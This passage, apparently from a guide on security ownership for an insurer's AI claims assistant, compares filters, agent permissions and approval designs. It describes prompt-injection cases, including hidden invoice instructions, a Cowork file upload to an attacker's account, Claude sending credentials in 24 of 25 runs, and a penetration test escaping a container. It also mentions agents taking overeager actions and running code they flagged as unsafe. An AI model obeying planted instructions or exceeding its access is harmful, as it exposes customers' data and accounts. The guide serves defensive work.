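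A separate experiment helps explain why harmless data could have this effect. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code and then had it continue passages from Wikipedia. Even after a single pass through the training data, its output had changed enough for a statistical test to detect the difference more often than not. The researchers didn't measure safety, but their result gives reason to doubt that training on one subject leaves a model's behavior on others unchanged.

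Fine-tuning also creates a privacy risk because models can reproduce passages from their training data. Zhou and colleagues consider fine-tuning data more exposed than the original training text because the sets are small and contain many duplicates. An insurer that fine-tunes on medical letters could find a policyholder's diagnosis in a summary of someone else's claim. It can avoid this by removing names and medical details before fine-tuning, or by putting a few invented examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning.

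The register needs separate entries for these measures. The insurer owns data selection and cleaning. The software firm owns the list of people who can start a training job, and it repeats the injection and jailbreak tests on the fine-tuned copy. The model developer still owns the original safety training, but nobody should record that training as evidence about that copy.

### Hosting open weights

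If the insurer runs open weights on its own servers, it takes over most of the developer's continuing work. Zhou and colleagues note that private deployments are common in finance, healthcare and government, usually for control over data. The insurer gains that control, and it also fully controls the model version, because the weights stay the same until someone replaces the file.

The original safety training comes with the weights, but the filters that a developer runs around its own hosted service generally don't. The insurer's staff have to filter inputs and outputs and watch for abusive accounts themselves. They could also fine-tune the model against prompt injection with a method like SecAlign, if they have the skill.

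Keeping the weights secret matters less when anyone can download them, but it matters again once the insurer fine-tunes the model on its own records, because a thief who copies the fine-tuned weights may be able to extract some of those records. Tampering is a risk either way, because an administrator with write access could replace the model with one trained to approve inflated claims. Tampering before the download falls under supply chain security.

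### Which model is answering

A customer of a hosted service receives only text, which doesn't show whether the provider has compressed the model or switched to another one.

Anthropic sometimes switches models openly. When Fable 5.2's safeguards block a request, Anthropic answers with Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology, Help Net Security explains. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes an earlier Anthropic plan to limit the model's help with developing advanced AI by changing the prompt or the model's internal workings without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and it reversed the decision within 48 hours. The plan would hardly have affected an insurer, but it shows that a developer can degrade answers without any visible sign.

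Model equality testing, which Gao and colleagues devised, checks statistically whether a service and a reference copy produce the same distribution of answers. A single odd answer proves nothing because models choose their words partly at random, so the test compares many:

1. The tester picks about 25 prompts, preferably from the real task.
2. The tester sends each prompt about ten times to the service and ten times to a trusted copy of the model, with the same settings.
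3. For pairs of answers to the same prompt, software counts the positions at which both have the same token.
4. The software computes a distance between the two sets of answers.
5. It shuffles the two sets together many times and recomputes the distance. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the models differ.

The distance, a version of a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, is:

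distance = (average matches within the reference answers) + (average matches within the service's answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two sets)

Suppose answers are 50 tokens long and two answers from the same source agree at 30 positions on average. If the service runs the right model, its answers should also agree with the reference answers at about 30 positions, so the distance should be close to 30 + 30 − 60 = 0. If they agree at only 27 positions, the distance is 30 + 30 − 54 = 6. The shuffling shows whether chance could easily produce a distance of 6.

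In simulations with five open models and ten samples per prompt, this test had a median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, of 77.4%. It did much worse at detecting a mild form of compression that stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. It always detected the replacement of one model by another, except when both came from the Llama family, where it detected the replacement about three times in four. Auditing a commercial service cost less than a dollar.

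The test raises a false alarm 5% of the time, so a weekly check would produce two or three a year even if nothing changed. One alarm is a reason to repeat the test with fresh answers before anyone accuses the cloud company. Repeating the test also makes it less likely to miss an alteration, since at the median power two independent rounds would both miss the same one only about 5% of the time.

The method needs a trusted copy to compare against, which the customer can make only if the weights are public. For a closed model, the customer is left with the register's weekly comparison with earlier answers, which detects only changes. Newer methods also need a reference. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one answer per prompt from the service, but about 100 from a copy of the model that the tester runs. *AgentProv* (2026) compares a model's choice of tools with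 a reference, which suits an agent such as the claims assistant.

Fingerprinting offers a partial answer for closed models. LLMmap distinguished 42 model versions, some of them closed, with over 95% accuracy from eight exchanges. It was designed to help attackers identify a model, but a customer could use the same technique to catch a crude substitution. It only recognises versions whose answers someone has already collected.

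A customer who buys through a reseller can also collect reference answers from the developer's own service. If the reseller's answers differ, the customer has good reason to ask what the reseller runs, although different settings could also cause the difference. Matching answers would show that the two services behave alike, but not what either one runs. None of these comparisons can show whether the bill is right, because some models generate hidden reasoning tokens that the customer pays for but never sees.

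## Filtering prompts and outputs

A filter is software that checks the text going into or coming out of a model and can block it, alter it or raise an alert. Any party that handles the text can run one, so an invoice may pass through several filters before it reaches the model. The claims assistant's register lists only the software firm's filter on incoming documents.

### Four kinds of filter

A fixed rule searches for a pattern that a programmer has written down. The software firm could, for example, delete any invoice text that is the same colour as the page. Rules take little compute and give the same result every time, and an assessor can read them to see exactly what they block. But this rule would miss an attacker's instruction printed in black at the foot of page nine.

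A trained classifier is a model, usually much smaller than the one it protects, that has learned from labelled examples to score how risky a text is. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter blocks or flags every text that scores above it. Some operators use a general-purpose model for scoring instead. Hosted filters may leave part of the decision to the customer. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), OpenAI's moderation service returns category labels or flags, and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety assigns severity levels. In both cases, a programmer still has to choose what the application does with the result.

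Marking separates trusted text from untrusted text with delimiters, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. It doesn't block anything, so the model may still follow instructions in the invoice.

An output check runs on the model's reply before a person or a tool receives it. In the claims assistant, a rule could compare every policy number in the reply with the claim on the screen. Google links input checks only to prompt injection, but it links output checks to four risks, including leaks of sensitive data. This makes sense because an output check can stop a leak whatever caused it, including a model error. But it catches only the kinds of leak its author expected. The policy number rule, for example, would miss a summary of a stranger's injuries that contained no policy number.

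### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares four dedicated filter models with general-purpose models on the same items.

| Filter | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
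| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% |

ShieldGemma rarely raises a false alarm but misses half of the harmful items. Aegis raises false alarms more often than WildGuard and also misses more harmful items, so the threshold doesn't explain every difference between the filters.

Rankings can also reverse on other data. In *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 filter models, the ShieldGemma family flagged harmless text far more often than it missed harmful text. This is the opposite of the earlier result, though the versions and settings may have differed. The software firm should therefore measure both error rates on the insurer's own invoices and medical letters before it sets a threshold.

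### Four places to run a filter

A filter can run in the model developer's service, on the cloud platform, in the application or at a company gateway, which is a server that routes an organisation's traffic to AI services. The table shows the usual arrangement for the claims assistant, but contracts can change it.

| Place | Who sets the threshold | Who sees the alerts | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
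| Model developer's service | Model developer | Model developer, while the customer may see only a refusal | Model developer |
| Cloud platform | Cloud company, or the software firm where the platform offers a setting | Cloud company, and the software firm if the platform reports them | Cloud company, or the software firm for optional filters |
| Application | Software firm | Software firm, and the insurer if the contract provides for it | Software firm |
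| Insurer's gateway | Insurer's IT department | Insurer's IT department | Insurer's IT department |

The model developer's filters may not run for the claims assistant, because a separate cloud company hosts the model. The software firm should ask that company which filters are active, and the register should list only those that someone can confirm.

A filter's location also determines which text it receives. A gateway between the handlers' laptops and the application receives the handler's question and the assistant's answer, but not the invoice, which the application adds later. It would therefore give the insurer little protection against instructions hidden in the invoice. A filter on the cloud platform receives the whole prompt, but possibly without any indication of which part came from a claimant. The application is the best place for the filter because its code can identify the source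 of each piece of text and apply a stricter threshold to invoices than to handlers' questions.

The insurer should also decide what the application does when the filter fails. It can stop reading invoices until the filter is working again, or keep reading them unfiltered. The software firm would write that behaviour into the code, but the insurer bears the consequences of either choice.

### CoSAI's table of prompt types

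CoSAI also divides responsibility by the type of text in a prompt. For each type, its table lists the party responsible for the state of the input under three types of service. The last column below applies the scheme to the claims assistant.

| Type of text | Rented infrastructure | Hosted platform | Finished software | Claims assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Customer | Customer | Customer | Insurer, whose handlers type it |
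| System prompt | Customer | Customer | Application developer | Software firm |
| Retrieved text | Customer | Shared | Application developer | Insurer for collecting the invoice, software firm for checking it |
| Tool call | Customer | Agent platform provider | Application developer | Software firm |

The claims assistant runs on a hosted platform, but the column for hosted platforms fits it badly. "Customer" would have to mean the insurer in the user input row and the software firm in the system prompt row. The assistant has no agent platform provider, because the software firm runs its own harness. "Shared" doesn't identify the responsible parties, and it breaks CoSAI's own rule of one accountable party.

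The column for finished software fits better, even though the software firm built the assistant to order, because the insurer uses a program that another company maintains and for which that company writes the system prompt and tool connections. An assessor using the table should therefore start from the insurer's position rather than from the contract with the cloud company.

Retrieved text is still a problem in every column. The claimant, who wrote the invoice, isn't a party to any of these arrangements, so whoever is responsible for the invoice's state can only check it when it arrives. That is why the last column splits the job between collecting and checking.

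CoSAI also has a row for built-in safety prompts, which it assigns to the model provider under all three types of service. That can't be right for an insurer that runs open weights on its own servers, because its administrators could delete such a prompt without the model's developer knowing.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic builds filters called Constitutional Classifiers for its own models. They target universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that work on most forbidden questions in a subject, and the published tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design. Researchers wrote rules for which content to permit and forbid, generated training examples from those rules, and trained one classifier for prompts and another for replies. This design increased compute use by 23% and refused 0.38% of production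 traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest published version, which works in two stages. A probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the model computes while it writes, scores every exchange with almost no added computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together, and the system combines the two scores.

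The researchers paid people to attack the system and rebuilt the older design for comparison. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| Version | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
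|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages without a probe | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Latest version | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the latest version and found one high-risk vulnerability. No attack got answers to all eight questions at half the normal detail. However, with substantial effort and automated tools, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version that had no probe.

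The saving in computing is the clearest gain. The older design adds 23% to the computing needed to run the model, while the latest adds less than 1%. The gain in robustness is less certain, because attackers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the new version and 13 in 695,000 on the older one. If the two were equally hard to beat, chance alone would favour the new version at least this strongly about 15% of the time. The fall in refusals also looks smaller on a like-for-like basis, where it starts from 0.073% rather than 0.38%. All the researchers work at Anthropic, although outside groups, including the British and American government AI institutes, also attacked versions of the system.

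A customer can't run this filter. The probe needs the model's internal numbers, which the interface doesn't provide, and Anthropic doesn't offer the classifiers as a separate product (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026, *BELLS-O*). An insurer that hosts an open-weight model could train its own probe. For the claims assistant, any such filter belongs in the register under the model developer, as a mitigation for users seeking help with weapons. The published tests provide no evidence that it stops instructions hidden in an invoice.

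### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test filters on fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which revise each attempt based on the result of the last. For most of the 12 defences they beat, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

| Defence | Kind | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
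| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Trained classifier | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Trained classifier | 71% |
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Marking or repetition | Over 95% |
| MELON | Comparison of two runs of the model | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Meta SecAlign | Training the model itself | 96% |

The success rate of a fixed set of attacks against the two marking defences had been as low as 1%. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants defeated all 40 challenges. Stacking several filters didn't solve the problem either.

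Unlike a dishonest claimant, these attackers had plenty of computing power, and their automated attacks on the classifiers received the filter's confidence score after every attempt. The software firm can withhold that score and limit how many documents one claimant may submit. But anyone can download three of the four classifiers, so an attacker could practise on their own copy. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

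*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a more favourable result for jailbreaks. A separate filter model cut the attackers' success rate to 3%, while a prompt that primed the model to refuse left it at 75%, no better than no defence. The study counted an attack as successful only if it produced a harmful answer, which is a sounder measure than the number of prompts a filter blocks. Its attackers and task differed from those of Nasr and colleagues, so both results can be right. An insurer worried about hidden instructions should give more weight to tests that used such instructions.

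Waibl and colleagues published a broader comparison of 33 systems from 17 developers in June 2026, including commercial products such as Lakera Guard. None of the three researchers works for a filter vendor. The best specialised filters caught 93–96% of harmful content, about the same as the best general-purpose models, and specialised filters as a class ran about five times faster. General-purpose models detected more jailbreaks on three of the four datasets, but closed frontier models cost ten to a hundred times as much. Two dedicated detectors did best on prompt injection. The researchers deliberately left out attacks optimised against a particular model, so the results can help the software firm choose a product but can't show how well that product would withstand a persistent attacker.

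A filter's test results also go out of date. The security company Sangfor put a filter into service on 30 March 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that by June the company's monitoring had found new threats getting past it. The researchers selected six and trained a new version of the filter for each. Sangfor had a team watching for such failures, but if the software firm installs a filter and nobody has the job of updating it, the measure listed in the register will get weaker over time.

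### A million requests and 5,000 false alarms

Most requests to an AI system are harmless, so even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a hypothetical platform handles a million requests a day, 100 of them malicious, and its filter catches 90% of the malicious requests and flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. Each day it would flag 90 malicious requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

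- True alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Missed attacks: 100 − 90 = 10
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 90 ÷ 5,090 ≈ 1.8%

A reviewer would read about 56 false alarms for every attack. At three minutes each, the queue would take about 254 hours a day, or 32 people working eight-hour shifts.

Measured false-alarm rates are both above and below the invented 0.5%. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.83%), and JBShield rejected one (0.06%). The next table keeps the 90% catch rate, which makes the low false-alarm rates look better than they should, because JBShield's low rate came from a more permissive rule that also rejected fewer attacks.

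| Harmless requests flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1.83% | 18,300 | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.06% | 600 | 13% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 50% |

The insurer's queue would be much shorter. If the assistant reads 2,000 documents a day, a 0.5% false-positive rate produces about ten false alarms a day. But the insurer may receive only one malicious invoice a month, so a reviewer would have to spot it after dismissing about 300 harmless documents in a row.

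### Who owns the queue

The cloud company is poorly placed to review alarms about the claims assistant because the account is in no-retention mode and the company's staff couldn't tell a strange repair invoice from a fraudulent one. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) describes the general problem that privacy limits can let an operator see what a filter decided but not whether the decision was right.

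Three Microsoft researchers tested three open filters on 13 public datasets. The filters missed 46–59% of harmful texts and flagged 6–10% of harmless ones. The researchers also used a second model to estimate whether each filter decision was correct. At its best settings, the second model picked out between 37.5% and 52% of the decisions as more reliable, but 15% of those were still wrong. It could help sort a review queue, but a person would still have to read much of it. The results also varied sharply between datasets.

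The claims department should own the queue, because its staff know the claims and can phone the customer. The software firm owns the filter and its threshold. The firm can lower the threshold to look careful, which leaves the claims department with more alarms to read. The two should agree on a maximum number of alarms a day, and the firm should need the insurer's consent to change the threshold.

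The register therefore needs another entry, "review flagged documents within one working day", with the claims department as owner and the insurer as accountable party. The testing company can verify it by adding planted invoices to the queue and counting how many the reviewers recognise. It also has to send planted invoices through the filter, because attacks the filter misses never reach the queue.

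### Which threats a filter can take credit for

| Threat | Credit for the filter | Measure that must work without it |
|---|---|---|
| Handler asks for harmful text | Plain requests, at the tested rate | Log of prompts under the handler's name |
| Invoice contains a known, copied injection | Most copies, at the tested rate | Limits on records and email |
| Invoice contains an injection written to beat the filter | None | Limits on records and email |
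| Reply reveals another customer's details | Details in a format that an output rule covers | Account opens only the claimant's record |
| Assistant changes bank details | None | Read-only database account |
| Forged invoice without hidden text | None | Handler checks the original before approving |

An assessor can test how much an attack path's risk depends on the filter by recalculating the chance of success without it. When the attacker in the earlier example rewrote his text, the filter missed it 90% of the time, and each attempt had a 4.5% chance of success. Without the filter, the chance would be 0.50 × 0.10, or 5%. If a path's risk is acceptable only with the filter in place, the path needs another mitigation.

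Some measures outside the model are unproven too. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for attacking software that checks an agent's actions, but leaves open whether such checks withstand a strong adaptive attacker. The read-only database account is a simpler case because it doesn't depend on judging text.

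## Agent identities, permissions and tools

The credentials an agent uses and the rights attached to them limit what an attacker can do through it, no matter how clever the hidden instruction is. In the claims assistant, a single tool call passes through four components run by three teams.

### One lookup, from the invoice to the database

In a collision claim, the claimant sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to look up the other driver. The handler has asked only for a summary of the invoice.

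1. The model writes a request to the lookup tool with the other driver's name in it.
2. The harness checks the request against whatever rules the software firm has written and passes it on.
3. A tool server, a program that offers tools to agents through a standard interface, turns the request into a database query.
4. The tool server asks the insurer's identity system, which manages accounts and logins, for a token, a string that works as a temporary pass.
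5. The database checks the token, runs the query and returns the record, which the harness adds to the next prompt.

| Component | What reaches it | What it can stop | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The handler's question, the invoice and the model's request | Any tool call | Software firm |
| Tool server | The request and the token | Requests that don't fit the tool's definition | Software firm |
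| Identity system | The name of the account and of the service it wants to reach | The issue of a token | Insurer's IT department |
| Database | The token and the query | Any query outside the account's rights | Insurer's database team |

Only the harness receives both the invoice and the request, so a check there could detect that the handler never mentioned the other driver. At the database, the query looks like any other lookup by the assistant.

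TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, describes the same problem in a chain of commercial products. A coding agent uses a tool server to read a support ticket that contains malicious instructions, then uploads a change to the code-hosting service GitHub with the developer's token. GitHub accepts the change because the token is valid, unless the customer has switched on a rule that protects the main copy of the code. By default, that rule doesn't apply to administrators. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Its specification leaves validation to the software that calls the server and recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but states that the protocol can't enforce either.

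### Whose credentials the assistant uses

Microsoft describes three ways for an agent to get access in its office software: on behalf of a user, as an application, or with a user identity of its own. In the first, which Microsoft calls the most common, the handler signs in and the assistant exchanges her token for new ones, each limited to one service it needs.

Letting an assistant borrow its user's rights is convenient, but a claims handler's job may require her to open any policyholder's record. The assistant can then open them all too, and so can anyone who plants a hidden instruction for it to follow. The log entry also carries her name. TecnoAndroid reports that when an agent acts for a user, Microsoft's system attributes risky activity to that user. Microsoft also applies the user's access policy to such agents, and its rules for agents cover only those using their own identity. An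 administrator who has written a rule for agents may not realise that it doesn't apply to agents acting for users.

Giving the assistant its own account allows much narrower rights, but the identity system has fewer ways to check that account. As of March 2026, Microsoft listed multifactor authentication, device checks and location conditions among the controls that didn't work for agent identities, since an agent can't respond to a login prompt. If the system rates an agent as risky, the only response Microsoft offers is to block it.

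Under either arrangement, Microsoft's identity system checks its access rules when it issues or renews a token, although some services can react sooner. An agent that starts following an attacker's instructions just after it receives a token may keep its access until the token expires.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and suggests that the answer may be a blend. A sensible blend for the claims assistant is to give it its own account with narrow permissions and record the handler's name in each log entry. The insurer can then close the assistant's account without locking out the handler, and an investigator can still find out who was using the assistant.

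### A credential for each claim

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a fixed program, because the agent's next action can depend on text that a stranger wrote. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, a paper by IBM researchers, says that role-based rights alone are insufficient for agents and recommends also deciding each request by its context, including who the user is, how sensitive the data is and what the task requires. For example, if the assistant's role lets it read customer records, a context rule could limit it to one customer's record while a handler has that customer's claim open.

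A separate credential for each task can enforce such a rule. When the handler opens a claim, the application requests a token that covers only the claimant's record and expires after, say, 15 minutes. The application must take the claim number from the handler's screen, because a hidden instruction could change a number supplied by the model.

The insurer's IT department configures the identity system to issue these narrow tokens, the software firm writes the code that requests them, and the database team makes the database enforce the limit. The register needs an entry for each of these tasks, because a narrow token doesn't restrict access unless the database checks the claim number.

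With these restrictions, the assistant could no longer search all claims for invoices from one suspicious garage, and a long task might fail when its token expires. The insurer could give fraud investigators a separate tool with wider rights and keep it away from documents that customers send in.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the user's credentials stay outside it, so an attacker who takes over the session can't steal them from the machine. For each session, the machine gets a token with reduced permissions, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own login.

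Limiting where an agent can send data doesn't prevent theft if an attacker can receive data at an allowed destination. Outside researchers reported this flaw in Cowork, which allowed traffic to Anthropic's interface because the product can't work without it. A malicious file in the user's folder carried hidden instructions and the attacker's access key, and Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed the flaw by allowing only requests that carry the session's token. The claims assistant's email rule has the same weakness when the claimant is the attacker.

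### Human approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or went online. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew, though the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. Confining the agent to a sandbox, where it could work without asking, cut the requests by 84%.

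Anthropic has since added a mode in which a classifier approves the safer actions. The classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond the task. Anthropic presents the mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox.

Approval also fails when the attacker deceives the person who gives it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee by email to run a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step had Claude read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment, such as blocked network traffic, would have prevented this. A fraudster could phone a claims handler with a similar request.

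For the claims assistant, the software firm builds the approval screen and the insurer provides the reviewers. ITWeb's *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* recommends showing the reviewer the proposed action, the supporting evidence and any exceptions. It also recommends that the connected system enforce spending limits that cover cumulative activity. If the payment system sends only payments over €500 to a manager, a gang could submit 40 forged invoices of €490 each and collect €19,600 without a manager reviewing any of them. The insurer therefore also needs a limit on the daily total.

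A few approvals for important actions are probably better than many approvals. Approving every payment takes the handler a minute and protects the money. If the handler also had to approve every lookup, they would soon do it automatically. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes another option, in which the user approves the agent's whole plan before it starts. This protects against a hidden instruction only if the agent can't change the plan after reading the invoice.

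### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL, the design in which one model plans from trusted text and another reads the untrusted text, fixes the plan in this way. If the handler asks for a summary of the invoice and an email to the claimant, the planning model writes a short program:

1. Read the invoice.
2. Have the second model extract the garage, the date and the amount.
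3. Put these into an email.
4. Send it to the address on the claim file.

The program contains no lookup, and the invoice can't add one. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from, so a rule can prevent text from the invoice being used as an email address. But the invoice still supplies the amount, so a forged amount would pass through all four steps.

Progent, an academic design from 2025, checks each tool call an agent makes, with little change to how the agent works. Ordinary software enforces rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. For the claims assistant, one rule might allow the lookup tool only if the customer number matches the claim on the screen. The software firm can write these rules by hand. A model can also draft them, but then the insurer depends on that model having understood the task.

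| Measure | Who can deploy it for the claims assistant | What the insurer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow rights for the assistant's account | Insurer's database team | Lookups of the other driver in collisions |
| Token for each claim | IT department, software firm and database team together | Searches across claims |
| Approval by a handler | Software firm builds it, insurer staffs it | Staff time |
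| Rules on tool calls, as in Progent | Software firm, with the insurer deciding what to allow | Legitimate requests that nobody foresaw |
| Separate planning and reading, as in CaMeL | Software firm, by rebuilding the harness | Tasks in which a document determines the next step |

None of these measures needs the model developer's cooperation. If the insurer had bought finished software, though, only the vendor could build the last two. The account with narrow permissions is the cheapest measure to start with, and it would still work if the software firm made a mistake in the other measures.

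### How five organisations assign identity and behaviour

TecnoAndroid compares guidance from Microsoft, AWS, the Cloud Security Alliance, CoSAI and Anthropic. It reports that only two of the five assign ownership of the agent's identity, and they divide it differently. They don't agree at all on who is accountable for the agent's behaviour.

| Organisation | Who answers for what the agent does | Result for the claims assistant |
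|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The customer, under every type of service | Software firm or insurer, depending on who counts as the customer |
| AWS | Whoever assembles the system | Software firm |
| Cloud Security Alliance | An "Agent Owner", who can't delegate the duty | Probably the insurer |
| CoSAI | Depends on how independently the agent acts | Software firm, possibly shared with another company |
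| Anthropic | No formal division | Each party, for its own choices |

Under CoSAI's general rule for access rights, the deploying organisation is accountable for agent identities. TecnoAndroid reports that AWS's guidance for AgentCore, its service for running agents, gives whoever assembles the system final responsibility for permissions and behaviour, and suggests putting controls in the infrastructure outside the agent. Microsoft supplies the identity system and lets its customer set the rules.

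SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, describes how Microsoft divides responsibility for its Agent 365 product. The platform provides monitoring, policy enforcement and audit records, while the enterprise defines what agents may do and owns the outcomes of actions taken under human authority. SoftwareOne calls this division reasonable but advises customers not to treat it as settled.

The argument for making the customer responsible for an agent's behaviour is that a supplier doesn't know the customer's business. An agent deleting files from a shared drive may be under attack or tidying up, and TecnoAndroid notes that a model developer can't tell which. The argument against is that whoever runs the harness, often a supplier, can best see what the agent does. Suppliers also have an interest in the customer taking the blame. Both arguments have some force, which is a reason to divide responsibility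 for behaviour into smaller parts. The insurer can decide which records the assistant needs, and the software firm can make the harness check each request.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) makes such a split by mapping the Alliance's existing control assignments, which cover 247 control objectives across five roles, to ten layers of an agent system. The Agent Owner is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does, including through sub-agents (other agents it puts to work). This role resembles the head of claims's job in the ownership register, and in both cases the title adds little without the power to suspend the agent.

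CoSAI also advises the parties to agree on accountability before they choose a model or start building. This is probably the most useful advice from any of the five, because the insurer has far more influence over the software firm before signing the contract.

### Autonomy levels and the rule of one accountable party

CoSAI adapts its autonomy scale from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, and shifts accountability for an agent's behaviour as the agent becomes more independent.

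| Level | What people do | CoSAI's example | Who is accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, no automation | Carry out every action themselves | Search | User or organisation |
| L1, human-initiated | Start each action | Code completion | User or organisation |
| L2, human-approved | Approve the agent's plans | Drafting documents | Application developer |
| L3, human-supervised | Monitor the agent actively | Automated testing | Application developer |
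| L4, human-on-loop | Handle exceptions only | Scheduled reports | Application developer and agent platform provider |
| L5, full autonomy | Review the results afterwards | Research agents | Application developer and agent platform provider |

The claims assistant's tools operate at different levels. Payments are at L2 because a handler approves each one. Emails are closer to L4 because nobody approves them or watches them being sent. An assessor should classify each tool separately, because otherwise the approval of payments will make the whole assistant look safer than it is.

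At L4 and L5, where people are least likely to catch a mistake, the shared accountability conflicts with CoSAI's rule that each component has exactly one accountable party. If the software firm had built the assistant on another company's agent platform, both companies would be accountable for the email that leaked the other driver's record. Each could then blame the other, which the rule is meant to prevent.

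Behaviour results from the model, prompts, tools and platform together, so no single supplier controls it. CoSAI could therefore argue that behaviour isn't a component, and that making one supplier answer for all of it might be unfair. The register's arrangement still works here, with one person for the overall risk and a separate owner for each enforceable limit. For example, the software firm would be accountable for setting the email limit, and the platform company for enforcing it.

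At L2 a person approves the plan, yet CoSAI moves accountability from the user's side to the application developer. This makes sense if approvals are often careless, as Anthropic's experience suggests. But it could leave a handler who approves an obviously forged claim with no share of the accountability. The register avoids this by making the insurer accountable for the handler's check and the software firm accountable for the accuracy of the screen she reads.

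CoSAI also asks for more evidence as autonomy rises. At L2 and L3, the organisation should test every quarter that people can override the agent. At L4 and L5, it should test the agent's shutdown switch every month or after each deployment. At L5, its contracts should also make the platform provider accountable for decisions that span several domains. An insurer could adopt these practical requests without accepting the rest of the scheme.

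### Two penetration tests of commercial agents

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. The IBM researchers carried out two in 2025, both on proprietary agent products that they don't name.

One product was an assistant that diagnoses faults reported on GitHub and proposes fixes. Anyone who could view a project could file a report, and the project's owner started the assistant by tagging the report. The researchers hid instructions in an empty web link, which doesn't appear on the page but remains in the raw text that the assistant reads. They could also invent an error message, and the assistant often treated it as real even when it contradicted the code.

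The assistant could run commands from an approved list, and the developers had banned dangerous options. They allowed "find", which searches for files, but banned one option that makes it run other programs. They missed a second option with almost the same effect. The researchers used such gaps to take control of the container, the isolated environment in which the assistant ran, and from there reached storage with copies of other projects that used the assistant.

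The other product let customers build chatbots with tools, including tools that run code. The model identified one of the researchers' programs as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. A debugging page also let users run code without involving the model. The container had unrestricted internet access, and data from one session remained available in later ones.

The paper recommends fixes but doesn't assign them to parties. The table adds the party that could have made each change.

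| Failure | Who could have fixed it |
|---|---|
| Assistant reads text that reviewers can't see | Assistant's developers, by removing hidden text or showing it to the reviewer |
| Approved commands can start other programs | Assistant's developers, by replacing general commands with narrow tools |
| Container reaches other projects' files | Developers and the team that runs the servers |
| Open internet access | Team that runs the servers |
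| Data left over between sessions | Team that runs the servers |
| Model runs code it has flagged as unsafe | Model developer in part, but isolation would contain the damage |

Most of these fixes lie outside the model, and the customers could have made almost none of them. The command list also shows that rules on tool calls, such as Progent's, are likely to fail on command lines. A rule on a lookup tool only has to check one customer number, but a rule on a command line has to cover every way of combining old, flexible programs.

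Two products are too few to show how common such faults are. The researchers also had access to the first assistant's code, which made the work faster, although they believe a determined attacker could have inferred the same information. They reviewed OpenClaw, the open-source agent, in February 2026 and found far more layers of protection, but also overlapping permission settings that users could easily get wrong. Its main session still ran outside a sandbox by default.

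### When a vendor says the user consented

Security Boulevard argues that AI vendors often classify attacks on their products as "social engineering" or user misuse rather than vulnerabilities. For example, in the review after the test of the GitHub assistant, its developers argued that a user who tags a report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent".

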